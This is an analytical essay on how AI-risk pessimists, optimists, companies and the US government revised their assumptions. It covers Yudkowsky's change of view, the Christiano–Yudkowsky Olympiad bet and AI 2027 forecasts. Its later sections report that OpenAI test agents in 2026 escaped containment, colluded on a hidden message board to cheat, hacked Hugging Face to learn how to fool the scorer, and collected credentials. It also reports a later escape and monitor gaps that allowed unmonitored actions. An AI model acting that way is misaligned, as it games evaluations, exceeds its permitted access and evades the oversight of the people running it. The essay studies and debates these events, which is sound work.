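In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about extinction, and the company's chief executive called for slower progress. Within two weeks, the technology journalist Carl Franzen replied in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). He argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that if it didn't, other powerful AIs would help people fight back. He is much more afraid of people using AI to hurt each other.

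Smith kept the premise that greater intelligence brings greater benevolence, and supported it by observing that richer human societies tend to be more peaceful. But humans evolved to live with one another, and nobody knows whether the pattern extends to machines. Franzen says experience has already taught him that smartphones and social media may have done far less good than he first believed. He treats this as a reason to manage AI's downsides, but remains hopeful about AI.

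In *The death of humanity*, the entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026) accuses pessimists of switching their prediction to extinction when the mass unemployment they had forecast didn't come. American unemployment stayed between about 4.3% and 4.5% through 2025 and most of 2026. That is evidence against forecasts that AI would already have destroyed jobs on a large scale, but it has little bearing on whether people can control a more capable system. Warnings about extinction are also older than Messer suggests, since Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014.

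Bregman makes the same accusation against sceptics, who he says retreated from "it can't reason" to "no business uses it" and then to "it's a bubble". Messer and Bregman both combine claims from different people. If one critic said in 2021 that AI could not reason and another said in 2025 that it could not make money, neither has changed position. To show that someone did, Messer and Bregman would have to track the same person's claims over time.

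Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, doesn't belittle the technology and has argued that something like AGI may already exist. He nevertheless tells Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that extinction by AI belongs with an alien landing on the list of things to worry about. He blames the July 2026 break-in at the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents on a badly designed test. In his account, OpenAI turned off the safety controls on purpose, which he considers reasonable, but failed to build a secure environment. He describes the thousand or so agents as copies of one program working in parallel.

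Kaplan may well be right that the environment was poor, which would explain how the agents got out but not why they went looking for answers where they were not supposed to go. That question hardly arises for him, because he objects whenever anyone describes AI as having intentions. Others can still test his account. If incompetence was the whole problem, agents with their safety controls off should stay inside a properly built environment, however capable they become.

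## Which assumptions have AI pessimists revised?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is probably the best-known AI pessimist, but he began as an optimist. In the late 1990s he believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it, so he wanted to build one as soon as possible. Noah Smith and Carl Franzen still hold a version of this belief, since they expect a very capable AI to value humanity.

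### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby date the change to roughly 2000–2003. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a 2001 design for a benevolent machine, shows an intermediate stage. By then he thought designers had to build benevolence in, because an AI might turn out to be "safe or uncaring", but he still regarded this mainly as a precaution.

The last step was to think of intelligence as an "optimisation process", something that steers the future towards a narrow set of outcomes. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky traces the discovery of his mistakes to this idea. Nothing about such a process determines which outcomes it steers towards, so a machine could be superb at filling the world with paperclips and never find a reason to stop. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he writes that his earlier plans could have ended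 in disaster.

He wrote these accounts five years later, partly to teach readers how to change their minds, so he had a reason to tell a tidy story. The 2001 design is better evidence because it records what he thought at the time. He soon disowned most of that too. Hibbard (2006), in *Two draft papers*, quotes him saying that he could not think offhand of any correct positive proposal in the design, though he stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

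He gave up a core assumption as clearly as any of the optimists did, and he changed his work accordingly. Like Fernando Borretti, he changed his mind through argument, as there were no powerful AI systems to observe at the time. Such systems have since appeared, and several of the premises he adopted instead have been tested against them.

### Did pessimists expect machines to misunderstand people?

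In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines that your mother is trapped in a burning building and that you own an Outcome Pump, a device that makes a chosen outcome happen. It doesn't understand English, so you set it to get her as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each restriction you add still leaves some bad outcome possible, and he concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

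Language models don't behave like the Outcome Pump, an imagined device that grants wishes literally. If you ask one how to get your mother out of a burning building, it will assume that you want her alive. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore think alignment is easier than they once did. His argument concerned what they called value identification, the problem of producing something that people can consult and that reliably tells good outcomes from bad ones. He did not claim that they had expected AI to be unable to understand people. An AI that understands human values may not be much use for value identification, because it could lie or say nothing. GPT-4 gives its judgements openly, and Barnett thought they were approaching those of an average person. He accepted that making an AI care about such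 judgements was a separate problem.

Yudkowsky replied in the discussion under Barnett's post that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting human values into the AI's goals. He compared progress on prediction to having very smooth ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. In May 2024 he added a note to the 2007 essay saying that its example was not about an AI and that its point was how much information human values contain.

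The older texts partly support both men. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that a superintelligent machine should learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and treat human happiness as its reward. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a machine clever enough to do that could surely tell a smiley face from a human being.

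Yudkowsky agreed that an AI could tell smiling people from smiley faces, but said that telling two things apart doesn't settle which category each belongs in. Suppose trainers give an AI three smiling people as good examples, and dogs, cats, boats and a car as bad ones. Much later, once it is very powerful, it sees smiley faces for the first time. The training examples fit both "smiling people" and "anything shaped like a smile", and nothing in the new pictures shows which one the trainers meant. He argued that more intelligence would not help, and that a neural network "the size of a planet, given the same examples" would fail in the same way.

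In 2006, Yudkowsky did not think a superintelligence would be too stupid to tell smiley faces from people, which supports his account of what he believed. But he also thought that training by example could easily teach a system the wrong category. Hibbard expected a system rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications to learn the human consensus. He was right to the extent that language models, which learn from human writing and then from human ratings, do put smiley faces and people in different categories. However, these models had vastly more examples than the systems Yudkowsky was discussing.

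MIRI's later work also describes two problems, getting an AI to understand what people want and getting it to act accordingly. In a 2016 paper on value learning, Nate Soares wrote that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended", as MIRI says it always believed. He also wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", which is the claim Barnett thinks events have weakened. In a 2017 talk, Soares used as an example the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He said the critical work lay mostly in designing a good way for an AI to learn values and in making sure it then pursued them.

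Rob Bensinger, another MIRI researcher, conceded part of the point. He and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people in general scientific ability, and he called this "an update to some of our models of AI". He also said that MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system adopt the goal its makers intended. Barnett seems right that MIRI used to count two hard problems, but MIRI is right that the one still unsolved was always one of them.

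When one of two obstacles shrinks, a pessimist should become less pessimistic, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose she gave people a 50% chance of specifying good goals and, if they managed that, a 10% chance of making a powerful AI adopt them. Her overall chance of success was 5%. If language models make the first step certain, the chance of success doubles to 10%, and her estimate of failure falls from 95% to 90%. Soares has said that choosing what to aim for is less than a fifth of the problem, so his estimate should change, but a small change is consistent with his view.

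After language models arrived, Yudkowsky revised a supporting assumption about how people would build AI and became more pessimistic overall. He called the success of deep learning "a huge update against alignment success", because nobody can easily see how a trained network reaches its answers. The possibility that language models might end up at the centre of powerful AI made him slightly more optimistic, since some of the system's thinking might then take place in readable sentences.

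### Can training make an AI care?

Bensinger argued that good values should be harder to instil in an AI than good judgement. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will tend to make mistakes elsewhere, so any training that rewards ability will correct those beliefs. In his words, reality "bites back". But an AI that doesn't care about people can be just as good at chemistry as one that does, so the same training won't correct its indifference. A critic in the same discussion objected that developers decide what training rewards, and can punish bad conduct as consistently as bad chemistry.

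Bensinger answered with the example of an AI whose makers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose it really wants to calculate digits of pi, but has worked out that it will do better for now by making diamonds. It behaves exactly as an AI that really wanted diamonds would, so training based only on behaviour cannot distinguish the two. That follows, but only if the AI already has a settled goal of its own and plans around it, which the critics doubt.

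Other critics questioned whether current systems have a clear line between predicting and wanting. They asked what evidence would show that training had changed only a model's predictions if it had changed how the model behaves across many situations. Vojta Kovarik, who defended MIRI's position, was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences. He thought the hard part was making powerful systems care robustly, and he gave a test for this supporting assumption. He said he would update his view if developers could build models that nobody could trick into ignoring their rules, even without extra filters on inputs or outputs.

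Soares also offered a test. He predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1990, if asked what superintelligent machines should do, would not come up with the idea of having them work out what people would want on careful reflection. But he admitted that the test was only loosely connected to the ability he cared about. A model that came up with the idea might be original without being benevolent, so even a clear result would do little to settle what an AI wants.

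### How sudden will it be?

In 2010 Yudkowsky endorsed a commenter's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English." AI can now understand English sentences but does not control the Earth. His defenders point out that the commenter was making a comparison with chess, where programs took a few decades to get from making legal moves to beating grandmasters, so the prediction could still come true. But fluent language has clearly arrived earlier, relative to other abilities, than Yudkowsky and Bensinger expected.

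People who take the danger of AI seriously disagree about how suddenly it will become powerful. Yudkowsky expects AI to pass quickly from having modest effects on the world to being beyond anyone's control. He argues that small improvements to chimpanzee-like brains eventually produced a species that went to the Moon. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, expects progress to speed up but remain continuous. He thinks someone will build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is great at it, and that the effects will show in the economy. He counts a takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

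If Christiano is right, people will see serious but survivable failures first and can learn from them, but if Yudkowsky is right, they will learn little from the early systems about the one whose failure they would not survive.

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for something to bet on. Yudkowsky named events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year or somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano didn't expect those either. He was willing to bet on rapid economic growth, but it was hard to see how Yudkowsky could win that bet before 2045 unless the world ended.

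They settled on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded his own estimate as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. (The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought it less likely still.) He also said how he would score the result:

credit to Yudkowsky = log₂(16% ÷ 8%) = 1 bit

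If no AI won gold, Christiano would get log₂(92% ÷ 84%), or about an eighth of a bit. One bit means somebody who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano added that neither had thought hard about the question, so it would also be reasonable to update very little.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced systems that had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The terms posted on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* required a credible announcement about an AI built before the contest. The market resolved to yes with Christiano's agreement, so Yudkowsky won the bit of epistemic credit at stake in their bet.

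Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. He normally counted the sixth problem as the hardest, but he had set a rule for when to count the third instead. In 2024 Google DeepMind's silver-medal system solved the sixth problem but not the third, which counted as the hardest under his rule because it was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra. In 2025 the sixth counted as the hardest, and both gold-medal systems failed to solve it. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal without the hardest problem would shift his view in the same direction as solving that problem, but by less.

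He expected a full win to raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. That multiplies the odds by 2.3, close to the factor of two between the forecasts. But he said the contest was poor evidence about smooth progress in general, because few people had been working on automated proofs and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Neglected fields are more likely than crowded ones to advance suddenly when funding arrives. He also said that a silver or bronze medal would not surprise him, and silver came a year before gold.

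The bet showed that Christiano had underestimated progress in mathematics, but not whether AI will jump to superintelligence. After the result, one participant said they had lost track of the models of the future that had led to the disagreement.

So far, AI research looks more like what Christiano predicted. He expected an AI that was mediocre at improving itself, and that describes the AI that leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks and that METR thinks has sped up the company's progress. Yudkowsky can reply that the jump in capability he predicts will come later, once AI no longer needs people in the loop. This is consistent with what he has always said, but it means that several years of gradual progress cannot refute him. That progress also cannot show that it is safe to take people out of the loop.

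### Moving dates in both directions

Pessimists have revised their dates for powerful AI more openly than any other assumption. Around the time *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and two of his colleagues each had a median of 2031. By November 2025, his median had moved to 2030 and theirs to 2035 and 2033. All three original medians were later than 2027, though many readers took the year in the title as the team's best guess.

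In 2026 the AI Futures Project moved to earlier dates in its forecasts for another milestone, the automated coder, an AI that could replace the whole programming staff of a leading AI company. Strong AGI would have to do much more than write software, so a forecaster can expect the automated coder sooner without expecting strong AGI sooner. The shift to later AGI dates in 2025 and then to earlier coder dates in 2026 may therefore not be a reversal.

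In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project also graded its own scenario, and judged that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had AI agents solving 85% of the problems in a standard programming test by the middle of 2025, but the best systems solved about 75%. The project judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

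At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 23 months between its publication and its superhuman coder in March 2027 would become about 35, which moves the coder to early 2028. The delay could be longer, because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, and a slow start would delay that speedup too. The 65% is a rough figure, because the forecasters graded their own predictions and decided how to combine very different measures. But they had published the predictions beforehand, with enough numbers for others to check the grading.

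Some of Tetlock's experts excused failed forecasts by saying that only the timing was off, and a pessimist who postpones a predicted date every year deserves the same suspicion. The AI Futures Project has a better defence than most because it explained its dates with a model of AI progress and reported where the model had predicted faster progress than occurred. It also moved a forecast earlier as well as later in response to new evidence, and someone protecting a conclusion would have little reason to choose an earlier date that could be proved wrong sooner.

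None of the three forecasters concluded from the slower pace of 2025 that a superhuman AI would be easier to control when it arrived. But a later arrival does make a good outcome somewhat more likely if people use the extra time for safety research.

### New arguments for an old conclusion

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Tom Adamczewski, 2019) describes a less visible kind of revision, in which researchers still concluded that AI might cause an existential catastrophe but changed their arguments for it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued in detail that giving an AI the right goals is hard, that one AI might leap far ahead of everything else, and that such an AI with the wrong goals could take over before anyone reacted. Critics disputed the leap, and by 2019 several prominent researchers had stopped relying on it. Christiano described a slow failure in which people hand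 more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets, until people can no longer take those decisions back. Others emphasised misuse or competition between countries. Adamczewski noted that nobody had developed these newer arguments as thoroughly as Bostrom had developed his.

There is a good case that this was learning. The first argument for a true conclusion is often not the best one. Doctors knew that smoking was linked to lung cancer before they understood how it caused the disease, and correcting a theory about the mechanism did not make cigarettes safe. Some of the change came from new people's arguments becoming prominent, since Christiano had not defended the sudden leap and then dropped it. In this comparison at least, the pessimist who does not assume a sudden leap is also less certain of disaster. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, while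 Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is almost certain unless people stop developing AI.

The newer arguments also lead to different predictions. If people lose control of AI gradually, we should see many smaller failures along the way, and see companies keep deploying systems they know have faults. If AI leaps ahead, there may be few warning signs. Lakatos counts a repair to a theory as progress if it predicts something new.

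The case that pessimists changed their arguments to defend their conclusion begins with arithmetic. Suppose a pessimist sees three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If she stops believing in one route, her total should fall to 19%. It can return to 27% only if she finds a new route of about the same size, and finding one every time she lost one would be a remarkable coincidence. If her total stays at 27% through several such exchanges, it probably never depended on the arguments.

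A second reason for suspicion is that detailed arguments attract more detailed criticism and are easier to refute than vague ones. A camp that drops each argument when critics defeat it will therefore end up with the arguments that are hardest to analyse. Its members could all be honest and still stay as worried as before. This would also explain Adamczewski's observation that the newer arguments were less developed, although new arguments are usually less developed anyway.

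To tell whether people are learning from events or defending themselves, outsiders can check how much weight those people said they gave an argument before events counted against it. Christiano wrote down how much an AI winning an Olympiad medal would change his view. MIRI had never said how much of its pessimism depended on value identification being hard, so when language models made it look easier, Barnett and MIRI could only argue over old essays. One reviewer of the dispute thought that many people had changed their minds between 2007 and 2023 and forgotten that they had. People who misremember their earlier view can look as if they are defending themselves even when they have learned from events.

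### Researchers who became less worried

Some people who have done alignment research now reject the pessimists' conclusions. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), two of them, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argue that developers have far more power over an AI than anything has over a human mind. Developers can read and alter every number in the network, and training adjusts each one directly towards the behaviour they want. Evolution had no such access to individual brains and could only give them a crude system of rewards, yet most people grow up with empathy for friends and love for their children.

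A common reply is that a developer can have access to a model's billions of numbers and still not know what they do. Yudkowsky counted deep learning as bad news for this reason. Belrose and Pope can answer that training works without anyone understanding the details, as it did when models learned to be polite. But this answer raises the problem in Bensinger's diamond example again, because such training responds to what a model does and may miss why it does it.

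Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to resemble the brain, made a different objection in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He found much of the argument reasonable for language models but expected the dangerous systems to be a different kind of AI that learns mainly by trial and reward. The 1% estimate dates from when models learned mostly by imitating human text. Developers now rely much more on rewarding results, the change that made Borretti more pessimistic. The systems of 2026 are therefore a harder test of Belrose and Pope's argument than GPT-4 was.

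Alex Turner revised his view of his own research. In 2021 he and his colleagues proved that, in many simple environments, the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open and gather power. Pessimists cited the theorem to support the premise that many different goals favour seeking power. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner objected that the proof concerns perfect strategies, while training produces imperfect ones shaped by whatever it rewards. His objection removed a supporting argument for the premise but did not show that the premise is false. He still worried about misuse by governments, and about people deliberately turning models into agents and setting them to work on enormous projects.

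Barnett moved further. In April 2024 he listed in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* the ideas that made him less inclined to support heavy regulation and more optimistic than most people in the effective altruism movement, where much of the concern about AI risk has developed. A year later he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. His conduct matches his stated views, as Bengio's does on the other side. He published his argument about GPT-4 before he co-founded the company, whose value depends on that argument.

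## Did the incidents of 2026 change what companies and governments assume?

The leaders of a company or government can disagree, and lawyers usually review its statements before publication, so actions that require it to give something up are often better evidence of what it assumes. In 2026, AI systems broke out of their developers' test environments, and several companies and the US government had to respond.

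### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each AI agent in the test, called ExploitGym, had to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around these controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network. Nobody had told the agents to do this. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, which OpenAI ran with weaker safeguards than its public products to see what the model could do.

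Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours the agents had found a way to work out the answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they got it. Their most common reason for the attack was to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

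Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know what that meant. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. That nine-day delay gives optimists less reassurance than a break-out caught within hours would have.

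### Two ways to read it

On one reading, the incident was a containment failure that better engineering would have prevented. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, blamed the company for neglecting basic engineering practices. She said talk of rogue machines benefits OpenAI because it makes the models look powerful and excuses the people who ran them. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor quoted by Scientific American, denied that the agent had run amok. Jerry Kaplan takes this view too.

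OpenAI's investigation gives this reading some support. When OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software it uses for the public ChatGPT, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. The company also found that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so this result may overstate how well the system would catch something new.

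Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when many agents run at once. Suppose the safeguards cut the chance that an agent attacks an outside system from one in ten to one in a thousand. If 1,200 agents act independently, the chance that at least one attacks is still 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. In July one agent's discovery quickly became available to hundreds of others.

On the other reading, the incident confirmed older warnings that AI would pursue goals its makers never intended. Pueyo, in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, called it "exactly what doomers predicted" and concluded that their other predictions had become more likely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better safeguards won't be enough as models improve, because the problem comes from how developers train them, which nobody knows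 how to fix.

OpenAI's account also supports this reading. A training run that contributed to the main model rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run. Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is close to the pessimists' premise that seeking power is useful for many goals.

The incident is weaker evidence for the rest of the pessimists' case. The agents' aims mostly stayed close to passing a test, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from taking private data. The agents were also stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Once OpenAI knew what was happening,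 it could shut the agents down. Pueyo's inference works for predictions that depend on AI acquiring unintended goals, but less well for the prediction that people will be unable to regain control.

OpenAI's description of the events changed over the summer. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced a "security incident during model evaluation". Five weeks later it called the same events a "warning shot" and, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported, concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. Both descriptions can be true, because a model can have a dangerous tendency and still be stopped by good containment. But they have different implications for how long containment will keep working as models become more capable.

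In September 2026, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, even though OpenAI had tightened its defences. OpenAI then told teams of agents to try to escape. It found that they could leave their test environments, move between systems and reach the live internet, but it found no trivial route that also evaded its monitors, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 22 October, METR and Redwood disclosed weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

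A competent engineer would look for holes by deliberately attacking the system, and each repair may have made the next escape harder. But if the July failure was correctable, escapes should become rarer, and the few months since, with at least one more escape, don't yet show that.

### What the companies promised and what they gave up

In February 2026, before any of these incidents, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

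Seven months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier". Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* describes him as leading a movement that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk then joined. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate on the speed of progress, and that countries cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others.

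The February and September positions both assume that slowing down alone only lets rivals pull ahead, even though they sound like opposites. A company that believes this should refuse to promise a unilateral pause and should also ask everybody to slow down together. The incidents may have made Amodei think that a joint slowdown was more urgent, but they don't seem to have changed his view of slowing down alone.

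Anthropic did accept some disadvantages on its own. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its fear of falling behind therefore did not rule out every unilateral pause, though this one covered only part of its work.

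OpenAI made more sacrifices that outsiders can see. In August it paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After the September escape, it stopped training its most capable models for another 11 days. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits people set for it. OpenAI also asked for mandatory national safety rules in September.

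In August, OpenAI stated its conditions for resuming the work, as Paul Berg and his colleagues had in 1974. But OpenAI decided for itself whether it had met them. METR and Redwood had not verified that it had fixed the weaknesses they found.

OpenAI has clearly replaced one supporting assumption, that its test environments can be relied on to contain its models. Before July it ran some internal tests without the safeguards it gives its public products, which makes sense only under that assumption. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's reasoning in all training and testing where its more capable models can use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI has kept the more basic assumption that people can stay in control if safeguards improve fast enough. In its August account, it wrote of keeping its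 safeguards "ahead of the risks" and of slowing capabilities when necessary.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied on 15 September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to hold back a model. His position assumes that each company can judge for itself when to wait. Meta presumably gave something up by delaying the launch, so his opposition to a joint slowdown does not show that he thinks the risks are imaginary.

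On 22 November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. He called for researchers to leave the "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His doubt about control is close to the views of Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky. The essay is evidence of Wang's own beliefs, but Meta would have to change what it trains or releases to show that it shares them.

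| Company | Assumption behind its public position | Policy | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Slowing down alone lets rivals pull ahead | No general promise to pause; a call for joint pacing | Some tests and several weeks of riskier training |
| OpenAI | People can keep control if safeguards stay ahead | Monitoring of internal tests; a call for mandatory rules | Two pauses in training and a planned release |
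| Meta | Each company can judge when to wait | No industry-wide slowdown | An earlier launch for one model |

### From "hoax" to voluntary controls

President Trump at first dismissed the alarm. In September he told an audience by phone that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported on 14 September that he thought the only safeguard the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

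Within about two weeks his administration had begun to act. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. On 29 September Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering making it binding.

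In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". It would consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Justice Department set up its own task force. In the founding memo, quoted in the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the department promises to protect American leadership and to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The department names foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that break the law as threats, but not an AI acting on its own.

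That danger does appear in the plans for the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and set deadlines. By the end of the year, each company was to hire an outside auditor and announce a process for ensuring that its models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The wording about unexpected access describes what happened in July. The president had called the whole thing a hoax in September, but by December his administration was asking companies to guard against a version of it.

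The assumption that slowing AI development means losing to China survived. In early November, after Democrats won the midterm elections, Trump said in a television interview that he didn't "mind guardrails". But he rejected any rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He also claimed that China has no guardrails, although it has regulated generative AI since 2023. Later that month he repeated that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

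Some of Trump's opponents share his premise that AI is a race. Senator Mark Warner wants guardrails but says America "does need to win the AI race" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*). Warner and Trump now both say that a country can have some safeguards without falling behind. This is a change for Trump, who previously assumed that any restraint would make America lose its lead, but he still assumes there is a race. Representative Yassamin Ansari went further in November and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

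The United States and China were most likely to drop the race premise in their talks with each other, because neither would fall behind if both slowed down. Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims were to share good testing practices, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also wanted no illusions about the rivalry. After the summit, he said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement included this. Such an agreement does not limit how fast either country can build more capable AI.

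### Belief or something else?

A new policy may come from a new belief, but at least four other motives could have produced much of the same conduct. They lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What we should see later |
|---|---|
| Changed belief | Costly precautions continue after attention fades, including ones outsiders can't see |
| Liability | Companies document their precautions carefully, meet the legal standard and stop there |
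| Public pressure | Visible measures follow elections and headlines, and weaken when voters lose interest |
| Commercial advantage | Companies favour rules they already meet and release delayed models when it pays |
| Fear of rivals | Companies and governments accept limits only if competitors accept them too |

Concern about liability explains some of OpenAI's conduct. The outside investigators agreed to cover only 7–13 July and not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and a company worried about lawsuits would welcome both limits. The Justice Department also plans guidance on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures, which gives every company a reason to keep good records. But Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail, and a company thinking only about lawsuits would hardly have volunteered that its staff saw signs of trouble in May.

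Trump's shift seems to be the one that public pressure explains best. His tone softened after his party lost an election, and he gave no new reason for thinking AI more dangerous. Public pressure explains the companies' measures less well when voters can't easily see them. Few people will ever know, for example, whether OpenAI monitors an internal test, though regulators and business customers might ask.

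Khlaaf's criticism is a version of the commercial explanation, since a company can advertise its models by warning how powerful they are. Mandatory rules could also help OpenAI commercially by burdening smaller competitors more. Shelving a model is harder to explain as advertising, but the reason could still be commercial, because customers may not want to buy agents that exceed their instructions. If OpenAI's reasons were only commercial, it would likely release the model as soon as customers would accept it, whether or not it had fixed the underlying tendency to exceed instructions.

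Fear of rivals explains why Anthropic dropped one pledge and then asked for joint pacing, and why Trump accepts safeguards only up to a point. But people who fear rivals can have different goals. Amodei's proposals suggest that he would most like everyone to slow down and races only because others do, in which case he would accept a joint slowdown that each side could verify. Trump has said that whoever wins the AI race wins in general, which suggests that he would most like to be ahead. A leader with that goal would refuse even a verifiable slowdown, or agree to one and then cheat.

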